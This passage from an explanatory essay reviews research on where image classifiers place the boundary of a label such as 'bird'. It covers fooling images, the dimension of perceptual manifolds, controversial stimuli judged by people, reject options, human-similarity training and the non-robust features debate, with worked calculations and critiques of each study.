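Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade with distance. An input far from all the examples therefore gets nearly the same score, and so nearly the same probability, for every label. Hein and colleagues describe getting this desirable guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an open problem. Yousefzadeh (2023) argues in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* that low confidence in an ordinary network mainly shows that an input lies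 close to a boundary between labels. Low confidence doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar.

### Sampling everything a network calls a bird

A collection of fooling images proves that they exist but not how common they are. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently gives a label. They call it the label's perceptual manifold and define it as

all images x, with every value between 0 and 1, for which the probability of the label is above 0.9.

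A search for samples from the high-confidence part of the "bird" region starts with an image of random values and repeats two steps. The first follows the gradient to raise the logarithm of the probability of "bird", and the second sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

They then estimate in how many independent directions the samples vary. The first measure, the participation ratio, starts from the variance λ of the samples along each of the principal directions of variation:

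participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² ÷ (sum of all λ²).

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36 ÷ 18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller has a median of about 2^(1/d). The median is 2 for points along a line but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions, because neighbours in high dimensions are almost equally far away. The measure underestimates d unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the authors treat its results for networks as lower limits.

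By either measure, the network's samples vary in far more directions than real photographs do. The table shows the participation ratios.

| Network | Dimensions of image space | Samples from the search | Real photographs with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
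| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour measure gives at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues reason that volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so networks must confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. They propose this as the origin of adversarial examples, because if the images that a network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

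CLIP has no fixed list of labels. It turns an image and a written description into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers searched for images that scored at least 0.6 with descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". They also used a meaningless string of letters as a control. The samples for this string had about as many dimensions as those for real descriptions, and all the samples looked like noise.

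### Eighteen networks compared

The theory predicts that networks with higher robust accuracy have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and that random static lies farther from those manifolds. The researchers tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found both trends. The search moved the static a squared distance of about 600 to reach the manifolds with the fewest dimensions, and almost nothing to reach those with the most. Searches that started from photographs of other things moved slightly less than those that started from static, so the trend isn't peculiar to static. A smaller comparison on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, showed the same pattern.

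A few of the samples were recognisable. The researchers single out the horse, dog and deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy. The sets for those labels had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% robust accuracy gave a recognisable dog and horse. A third, with 43%, gave nothing recognisable for any of the ten labels, and its participation ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016. "Bird" is one of the ten labels, but the researchers don't single out any bird images. They judged the images by eye, so we don't know how many people would agree.

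One weakness of these comparisons, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that they use the same 90% confidence threshold for every network. Robust networks seldom reach 90% even on real photographs, so the search may travel farther in them partly because the threshold is unusually high for them. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at, say, its median confidence on real birds.

The other weakness is that the two predictions aren't independent, because the distance and the dimension come from the same searches. When a search barely changes its starting image, the distance is small and the samples keep the variety of the static they started from. When it has to change the image more, the gradient has more chance to impose a common pattern, which lowers the number of dimensions.

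### Checking the distance formula

Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and distance with a simplified model. In place of the network's set they use an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre and the test image are both random points in image space. Their formula is

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d) ÷ 6 + [the larger of 0 and √(d ÷ 6) − R]².

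The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each of these directions adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random values. The second term covers how far the test image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In the paper's simulation, the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3.

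For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052 ÷ 6 ≈ 509, and the second is zero because √(20 ÷ 6) is only about 1.8. For d = 3,060, the first term is 12 ÷ 6 = 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, so the total is about 13.

The paper's text gives about 500 for low dimensions, which matches the formula, but about 50 for full dimension, roughly four times the formula's value. They differ because the appendix simplifies the ellipsoid to a sphere of radius R, which contains many points that lie outside the ellipsoid along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives a little over 50, so the text's figure is sound and the formula is inaccurate for full dimension.

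The distance still falls steeply as the dimension grows, so the qualitative argument still holds. But a squared distance of 50 is a straight-line distance of about 7. An attack within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 moves an image a straight-line distance of at most about 1.7, and the standard network labels no test image correctly under such attacks. The boundaries of real networks are therefore much closer than the simplified model predicts, and dimension alone doesn't explain the difference.

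### Dimension is not volume

The larger difficulty is the step from dimension to volume. None of the objections here comes from the paper.

Plain static has the highest possible participation ratio, because all 3,072 values vary independently and equally. A finite sample lowers the estimate slightly, so a million images of static would score about 3,063. A set of a million samples from the standard CIFAR-10 network scored about 3,060. The search changed those images very little, so their score may reflect little more than the static they started as. A million 224 × 224 images of static would score about 131,000, which is also close to the published figures. CLIP's score of 2,650 on small images is clearly lower than the score for static, so the search had a measurable effect on those images.

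A set can also vary fully in every direction and still fill only a tiny share of image space. If a network accepted only images whose values all lay between 0.25 and 0.75, the participation ratio of that set would be 3,072, but its share of image space would be (1/2)^3,072, or about one part in 10^925. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, the set of images given a probability above 0.9 has a ratio near 3,060. These sets can't each fill most of the space, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two labels at once. The ellipsoid in the simplified model can't be used to estimate volume either. With radii from 6 to 30, it would have about 10^275 times the volume of the whole image space, which is impossible for a set of real images.

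The comparison with photographs is unfair because the "human" figure of 10 to 20 describes photographs that people took, not all the images that people would accept. If we add faint noise in any direction to a photograph of a bird, people still see a bird, so the human concept also extends in every direction, at least for a short distance. A fair comparison would require searching from the same static for images that people accept.

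CLIP's threshold of 0.6 is also a problem, because Salvatore and colleagues report that real photographs typically score only about 0.3 with simple descriptions, and white noise about 0.25. The set of images above 0.6 therefore leaves out typical photographs of bedrooms, so we can hardly treat it as CLIP's concept of a bedroom. It does show that a search can find noise that scores far higher for the description than any ordinary photograph does. The result for the meaningless control may mean that CLIP treats real words and gibberish equally badly, or that the measurement mostly reflects the search and would give a similar result for any target.

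*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive* used an earlier method that does not depend on static. The search starts from a training photograph of something else and can move only in d randomly chosen directions. If it reliably reaches the label with few directions, the set of images given that label must extend along most of the remaining dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to raise confidence in any of the ten labels above 50%, which puts the dimension of each set above 3,000. Starting from other kinds of image made no difference.

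This supports the claim that the sets are broad, but it casts doubt on dimension as a measure of fault. In these experiments, networks with higher accuracy and better resistance to blur, noise and similar damage had sets with more dimensions. In the 2026 comparison, networks with better resistance to adversarial changes had sets with fewer dimensions. Both findings can be true, since a good bird classifier ought to accept a bird photograph with noise added in any direction. A tester who knows only that a bird region has 3,000 dimensions can't tell whether that is good or bad.

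In the 2026 study's firmest result, the researchers' search succeeded for all but two of the 180 combinations of network and label, and in standard networks a small change to random static was enough to produce a confident label. This is strong evidence that false inclusions exist a short distance from static, whatever share of image space they occupy.

### The same network, searched differently

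Fort, a co-author of the 2026 study, had already shown how much the search rules affect what a tester finds. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also looked for images that match a written description according to CLIP, but they didn't adjust the pixels directly. They built each image from many layers, from a single block of colour up to a full grid of 224 × 224:

image = ½ + ½ × tanh(sum of all the layers, each stretched to full size).

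The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every pixel value stays valid. The search adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps. At each step it makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels, adds random noise, and follows the average gradient of three CLIP models. Because of the shifts, a pattern that works only in one exact position gets little reinforcement.

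The researchers compared three versions of the method. Adjusting the pixels directly gave the familiar noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers as well gave natural-looking scenes, such as an erupting volcano or Cambridge on a winter night. None of the models had been trained to make images. The full method also worked with a single CLIP model, although three gave slightly better pictures. Fort and Whitaker conclude that the images matching a given description include both recognisable pictures and noise, and that the search method determines which kind it finds.

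They say they have no full theory of why the layers help. One likely reason is that changing a coarse layer alters many pixels at once, so the search favours broad shapes over fine speckle. The finished images had the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs.

This result shows that CLIP has learned something about volcanoes, even though one search for "volcano" returned noise. The layers favour smooth images but don't contain the shape of a volcano, so the shape must have come from CLIP. The volcano image doesn't show that CLIP's concept is sound, because CLIP still matches the noise to the description, and each noise image is a false inclusion.

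Neither search draws a fair sample of the images a network accepts as birds. Pixel searches from static tend to find the accepted images nearest to static, and layered searches tend to find smooth ones. Even a fair sample could mislead, because almost all possible images look like static. If a network accepted every real photograph of a bird and only one in a billion images of static, an image picked at random from those it accepted would almost certainly be static.

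A tester can learn more by running several searches and reporting the rules of each. The evidence for the layered method is a gallery of pictures with no human ratings. The researchers note that quality varied between runs and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They also steered the search away from images of written text, because it would otherwise produce images that spell out the description. A useful control would be to run the layered search on a meaningless description, as in the 2026 study. If it returned convincing scenes, we would have to attribute more of the result to the search itself.

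### Letting the classifier refuse

If static has no correct label, one remedy is to let the classifier refuse to answer, most simply whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This removes low-confidence "bird" labels on static, but it can't catch fooling images, because the search that produced them has already raised the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, no such threshold can solve the problem.

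Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of their patterned images to ImageNet's training set as a separate class and trained a new network. Images newly evolved to fool this network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The same remedy failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

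Despite its success on ImageNet, the new network rejected many pictures that looked like real objects. The researchers showed it 70 pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula, choosing ones that resembled real objects, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to recognise the style of picture the formula produces, and would presumably have rejected a clear picture of a bird in that style too.

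Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread probability evenly over all the labels when given noise. In one version, half of each training batch was smoothed noise. In the other, they first altered the noise by up to 0.3 per value to raise the network's confidence, much as in adversarial training. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, where 10% means an even spread.

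| Images | Standard training | Trained with noise | Trained with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

After training with ordinary noise, a search could still find noise images that the classifier labelled with high confidence. A classifier trained with worst-case noise withstood the same search, even though the search used 200 steps and the training only 40, and its error rate on test photographs didn't rise. But neither kind of training lowered the confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs mostly show things outside the ten labels. A bird classifier trained with worst-case noise would stop labelling static "bird" but might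 be as confident as before about a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

More recent work concentrates on such unfamiliar photographs. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others. Among the new birds that it labelled with at least 90% confidence, an ordinary confidence score with its default threshold accepted 44%. Their method checks whether the image resembles the training examples of the proposed species, for instance whether it lies close to those examples and closer to them than to any other species. It uses the weakest of these results and combines it with a check on whether the network's internal description of the image is unusual overall.

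The method accepted 20% of the confidently labelled new birds, but it also refused 41% of the birds it should have known, compared with 24% for the ordinary threshold. When the researchers made the ordinary threshold strict enough to refuse 41% too, it accepted 26% of the new birds, so most of the improvement came from refusing more often. On a separate aircraft test, a stronger network raised the accuracy on known types, but it also raised the share of confidently labelled unknown types that the ordinary threshold accepted, from 48% to 87%.

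These figures need careful interpretation when the question is whether a classifier has learned "bird". Refusing an unfamiliar species is correct for a classifier of species, but it is a false exclusion for a classifier of birds, because the species is still a bird. More relevantly, the method accepted none of the photographs of textures that Chen and colleagues used as a second test. However, these were ordinary photographs that no search had altered to get past the checks.

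*Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) trains a network to estimate how far an input lies from each class, and rejects any input that is far from all of them. Chetan and Kwatra make training examples by moving each data point a known distance away from the surface on which its class seems to lie. In principle this addresses the cause of the problem, since static would be far from every class. They tested it only on artificial shapes such as concentric spheres, whose surfaces are smooth and easy to estimate. Photographs of birds are a much harder case.

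With a reject option, the bird region contains only the images that the classifier labels "bird" and doesn't refuse. The tester has to rerun every search on the combined system, with the refusal step included in the gradient. For example, one alarm caught every altered image at first, but none once Borji's search included the alarm in its target. The tester also has to count the clear birds that the system refuses.

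## Asking people to judge images on which classifiers disagree

The searches described so far test one classifier at a time, and people then have to check whether each image still shows what it did before. A tester can instead search for a controversial stimulus, an image that two classifiers confidently label differently, such as "bird" and "frog". At most one label can match what people see, so every clear human answer counts against at least one classifier.

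Ordinary photographs are an inefficient way to compare good classifiers. If two classifiers agree on 95 photographs out of 100, a tester needs about 20,000 human judgments to get 1,000 that could favour one over the other. With controversial stimuli, which are images on which the classifiers disagree, every judgment can favour one of them. This method also doesn't need to assume that a small change leaves a picture's content unchanged, because people judge the finished image. But it can't find mistakes that both classifiers share, such as accepting the same static as a bird, because they don't disagree about those images.

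### Digits and small photographs

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method. Their search starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise a score. For classifiers A and B, where A should see a bird and B a frog, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

A's probability of "bird", 1 − A's probability of "frog", B's probability of "frog", 1 − B's probability of "bird".

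If the four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.80. Taking the smallest prevents one classifier's high confidence from making up for another's low confidence. The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75.

They also changed the last step of each network so that every label got its own probability between 0 and 1. The probabilities no longer had to add up to one, so a network could detect several things in an image or nothing. People likewise rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present.

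In a test with handwritten digits, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When the search was for images on which two ordinary networks disagreed, the results usually looked meaningless, so people agreed with neither network. One of these networks had been trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs, all labelled as non-digits, but it still detected digits in meaningless images.

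The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. The researchers ran it twice, with new images and 30 new people each time. The table shows the correlation between people's ratings and those of six of the classifiers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Classifier | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
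| Joint Energy Model | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, per-pixel limit | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, straight-line limit | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 |

VGG-16 predicted people's ratings best on ordinary photographs but was among the worst on controversial images. A tester who used only photographs would have picked it as the most human-like.

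The Joint Energy Model has the same design as the Wide-ResNet, but it is also trained to recognise which images are likely to occur. It did best overall, although its lead over the adversarially trained networks on controversial images was too small to be reliable. The training may not explain all of its advantage over the Wide-ResNet, because the model also refines its internal description of each image in 20 steps before classifying it.

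"Bird" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, but Golan and colleagues don't report results for it separately. Their instructions also make the study less useful for counting false inclusions. In pilot runs, some people rated every category zero unless the image was a natural photograph. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This produced comparable ratings, but it discouraged people from answering that an image showed none of the categories.

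### How well could any classifier do?

None of the classifiers predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did. This comparison matters because people disagree with each other, so even a perfect classifier can't match all of them. The best agreement with human ratings that a classifier could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Researchers usually calculate a lower and an upper bound. Suppose ten people each choose between "bird" and "frog" for each of three images. We get the lower bound by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other nine, and the upper bound by comparing it with the majority of all ten. A tied vote counts as half a match.

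| Votes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bird, 0 frog | 100% | 100% |
| 8 bird, 2 frog | 80% | 80% |
| 5 bird, 5 frog | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 77% |

On the second image, the eight people who chose "bird" match the majority of the others, and the two who chose "frog" don't. On the third, each person who chose "bird" is compared with four others who chose "bird" and five who chose "frog". The reverse is true for each person who chose "frog", so everybody disagrees with the majority of the others. A classifier that always gave the most popular answer would score 77%, the highest possible score.

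Two people picked at random would agree less often than this, only 64% of the time on the second image. It is therefore important to check whether a study compares a classifier with the majority or with individuals.

### Robust networks on images that look like objects

When Golan and colleagues made images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise what the images showed. This is evidence of a mismatch between the networks and people, but it is little help in finding where a network separates birds from frogs, because the network was never trained to separate objects from meaningless patterns. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce.

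The pictures came from BigGAN, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers and a label into a picture. The search adjusted 128 numbers that controlled the picture's details and two that set the mixture of the two target labels. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 versions at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and favoured pictures for which each classifier gave its own target label a high probability. The method needs only the classifiers' probabilities, so a hidden gradient doesn't help a network pass.

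The four classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All had adversarial training with the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. The eight target labels were four animals (indigo bird, lion, golden retriever and tailed frog) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). The researchers kept three images for every combination of two classifiers and two labels, which gave 1,008 images.

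Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image got ten judgments. For each image, people chose between the two target labels and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit. The table shows how often each network matched people's choices on the images made to target it.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
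| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Guessing would match a person's answer 50% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched it 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so most of the images weren't ambiguous to people. On images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their answer only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. The result was similar for answers that people marked as certain.

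A second measure also included how confident people and networks were. On a scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, which is weak but statistically reliable agreement. The two transformers' scores were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

### Was a score near 50% forced?

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether the design forced these scores, since the two networks that an image targets always give opposite answers. They took one network's predictions as the preferences of an imaginary average person, and added enough random variation to make simulated people disagree with each other about as much as real people did. They then scored all four networks against the simulated answers. The network that supplied the preferences scored 85.5 to 87.9%, depending on which network it was. A network whose boundaries matched people's could therefore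 have scored far above 50% on the images made to target it.

However, the design forced the four scores to average about 50% whatever people answered, because each answer matches exactly one of the two targeted networks. This is also true for the images on which people were unanimous. The paper doesn't discuss this constraint. The experiment could still have found one network much closer to people than the others, for example with one scoring 86% and the other three averaging about 38%, but it didn't. The 50% average isn't an estimate of how often these networks are wrong about generated pictures in general, because the search kept only pictures on which one of the two targeted networks had to be wrong.

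This constraint doesn't apply to networks that an image didn't target. On images made to split the three pairs that excluded it, each of the four networks matched people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time. The researchers also tested 17 robust networks from RobustBench that had played no part in making the images. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

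The 17 networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. If they all shared one wrong boundary, we would expect them to agree with each other more often than they agreed with people. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to differ from network to network, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers. We can't tell whether the differences come from the networks' designs or from random variation in training, because the researchers had only one trained copy of each network.

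Among the 17 networks, robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. The researchers found no reliable relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest one. This is compatible with the wormholes that Gaziv and colleagues found, since adversarial training can move a network's boundary closer to people's in some places but not others. Such training controls a network's answers only near real photographs, and these pictures didn't have to be near any.

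### What the images leave untested

Every network was trained to resist, or ranked highly for resisting, changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Networks trained to resist other kinds of change might match people better. The study used only pictures that BigGAN can generate from a mixture of two labels, so it doesn't cover static or most other unrecognisable images.

As in the experiment on wormholes, people couldn't answer "none of these", so all ten people might choose "indigo bird" over "garbage truck" for a blue smudge. The confidence ratings help only partly, because someone can be certain that "bird" is the better of two bad options. A tester who wants to count false inclusions should add "neither" as a third answer.

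The comparison also favours people because the researchers could search for each network's particular weaknesses but not for any one person's. A picture made to exploit one participant's vision might lead that person to give an answer that the other nine would find absurd. This objection applies less to the results for the 17 further networks, because the search targeted neither those networks nor the participants.

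Reznik and colleagues report no separate results for birds, although their design should provide 252 images with "indigo bird" as one of the two labels. If people clearly see a frog in one of these images, the network that answered "indigo bird" has made a false inclusion, and if they clearly see a bird, the other network has made a false exclusion. The researchers have published the images and all the answers, so a tester could count both kinds of mistake without running a new experiment.

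### Between a duck and a rabbit

A smaller study did measure a boundary on one side of the bird region. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made pictures that change gradually from a duck to a rabbit. They gave an image generator, Stable Diffusion, a mixture of two descriptions:

description = (1 − α) × "a duck" + α × "a rabbit".

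They made 300 pictures with α between 0.3 and 0.7 and asked people to call each one a duck or a rabbit. For eight ImageNet classifiers, they added up the probabilities of the duck labels and those of the rabbit labels, then compared the totals. They then estimated the value of α at which each person or classifier would switch from one answer to the other.

People switched close to the midpoint. The classifiers switched earlier, so they tended to answer "rabbit" for some mixtures that people would still call ducks. Most also switched more abruptly. Both convolutional networks and transformers switched earlier than people, which suggests that network design isn't the main cause. In a second series, from elephant to rabbit, the classifiers were again more biased than people, but the difference was smaller.

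These pictures are deliberately ambiguous, so most of them count as neither false inclusions nor false exclusions. The midpoint between the two descriptions isn't a correct boundary either, because it depends on how the generator represents them. It is more useful to compare people with classifiers on the same pictures, and their boundaries differ. Hu and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated pictures.

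### Classifiers that work by drawing

The Joint Energy Model did well in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so perhaps a classifier matches people better if it learns what birds look like as well as how to tell them from other things. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested this idea with large image generators that had never trained as classifiers. For a generator that learned to remove noise from pictures, the method works like this:

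1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Ask the generator to restore the image, given the description "A bad photo of a bird". Do the same for every other label.
3. Measure the squared distance between each restored image and the original.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the label with the smallest weighted average distance.

If the picture shows a bird, the description "bird" should help the generator restore it. The researchers tested three generators, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, on 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and other unusual images that 90 people had already labelled. (Parti doesn't remove noise, but calculates directly how probable an image is for each description.)

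On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Imagen classified by shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated images.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It counts how often a person and a classifier are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance:

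error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they agree on 78%, their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.31. Imagen achieved this score, the highest in the comparison. CLIP scored 0.28, Stable Diffusion 0.26, Parti 0.23 and a standard ResNet-50 0.21. People's scores with each other were still substantially higher.

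In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the score for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure, if its results on the rest were independent. By this measure, Imagen's errors are still mostly independent. They also calculated the uncertainty for 52 earlier networks tested on the same images. The gap between people and networks remained clear, but no network's score clearly differed from those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking. Imagen wasn't among the 52, but its small lead over CLIP needs the same caution.

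Preferring shape to texture doesn't by itself make a network's errors more like people's. When Jaini and colleagues added noise to a ResNet-50's training and test images, its share of shape answers rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

The study is evidence that the distorted pictures image generators get wrong are somewhat more like the ones people get wrong. It doesn't locate the edge of the generators' bird regions, because the pictures weren't chosen to expose mistakes in these particular models. Reznik and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether generative classifiers have more human-like boundaries on ImageNet-sized tasks. Searching for pictures that expose these classifiers' mistakes would also take a lot of computation, since the generator has to restore each candidate picture many times for every label.

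### Training on human judgments of similarity

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks to copy people's judgments about which things are alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe the task in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. People see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. Most of the vision models the researchers tested chose the cat, apparently because of its background and texture.

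*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports the full study. Lampinen and Greff explain that the existing data held millions of human judgments but covered only a few thousand images, so large networks trained directly on it quickly overfitted and lost many of their earlier skills. The researchers first adjusted the output of SigLIP, an existing model, until its choices resembled people's. This "teacher" matched people 61.7% of the time, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the teacher to judge a very large number of ImageNet triplets and trained other networks to reproduce its judgments, including its uncertainty.

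New judgments of image triplets were collected from 473 people to test the results. Some triplets showed very different things, some showed things within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36.1 to 57.4% | 65.7 to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4 to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

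Some scores are higher than the agreement between people because the networks only had to match the majority answer. The last column shows how well an individual matched the majority of the others, and individuals are less consistent than a majority.

The training greatly improved the networks' judgments about very different things. On category boundaries, ordinary classifiers were already near or above the human level before the training. They could score that well even with unsound boundaries, because each boundary triplet only requires a network to pick out the picture that doesn't belong with the other two. A network can do this for clear photographs even if it also classifies a great many images of static as birds.

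The training also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that fooled ResNet-50. When the networks had to learn new categories from one example each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, which included a test on bird species. These results are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes on unusual photographs.

But the training changes how far apart a network places different things in its internal representation. It can move owls away from trucks without determining where, between the two, the label "owl" should stop. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran their main tests on natural photographs. A tester could find out more by searching for pictures where a network and its retrained version confidently disagree about whether the picture shows a bird, then asking people which one is right.

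## Finding out whether the odd regions follow a pattern in the data

When a classifier labels an altered truck or a patch of static "bird", the image may contain a pattern that also appears in real bird photographs but that people ignore, or the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place by chance. One way to find out which is to train a new network on such images and test whether it can recognize real birds.

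### Learning about birds from pictures of cars

Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Give every training photograph a new label. In one version the new label is random. In the other it is the next one on the list, so every car becomes a "bird" and every bird a "cat".
3. Use a gradient search to alter each photograph so that the first network gives it the new label. The change is at most 0.5 in straight-line distance, or a little over two brightness levels if it is spread evenly over the image.
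4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their original labels.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* illustrates the idea with two labels. The new network is trained on pictures that clearly show birds but are labeled "bicycle", and pictures that clearly show bicycles but are labeled "bird". It then does well on ordinary photographs of both.

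The researchers also ran the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet labels, including "bird". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With shifted labels, a network that relied on what people see would do even worse, because it would call real birds cats. Every training image labelled "bird" showed a car, and only the small changes connected those images to real birds. If the changes had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could hardly have learned from them to recognise birds. The likeliest explanation is that the search had added faint patterns that also occur in real photographs of birds. (CIFAR-10 is the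 better guide here, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet labels in the nine groups are for dogs.)

As a control, the researchers made the altered images with an adversarially trained network, which such small changes seldom fool. The new network then learned the visible content, giving 65.5% of the clean test photographs the shifted label and 5.8% the correct one. When an ordinary network had made the images, the new network gave 16.2% of the test photographs the shifted label and 43.7% the correct one, so the faint patterns had influenced it more than the visible content.

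In another experiment, they started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity near the end of an ordinary network as a training photograph did, much as in the metamer experiments. The resulting images didn't resemble the photographs, but a new network trained on them with the photographs' labels classified 45.6% of real test photographs correctly. At least some of the noise that networks accept therefore contains patterns found in real photographs.

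### Leaks and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the experiment in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the search may also add faint traces of features people use, and that the new network could learn from these. He estimated that such leaks explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in the version with random labels. This objection applies less to the version with shifted labels, because there the visible content consistently goes with the wrong label.

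The definition of a non-robust feature also has a loophole, which Goh (2019) explored in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature can be the sum of a score for how much an image seems to show a beak and the strength of some meaningless pattern that is rare in photographs but easy to insert. The sum still predicts the label, and a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction, so the sum meets the definition even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every set of images has non-robust features. But the relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the definition. As Ilyas and colleagues note, a network that had learned only meaningless insertions wouldn't recognise unaltered photographs.

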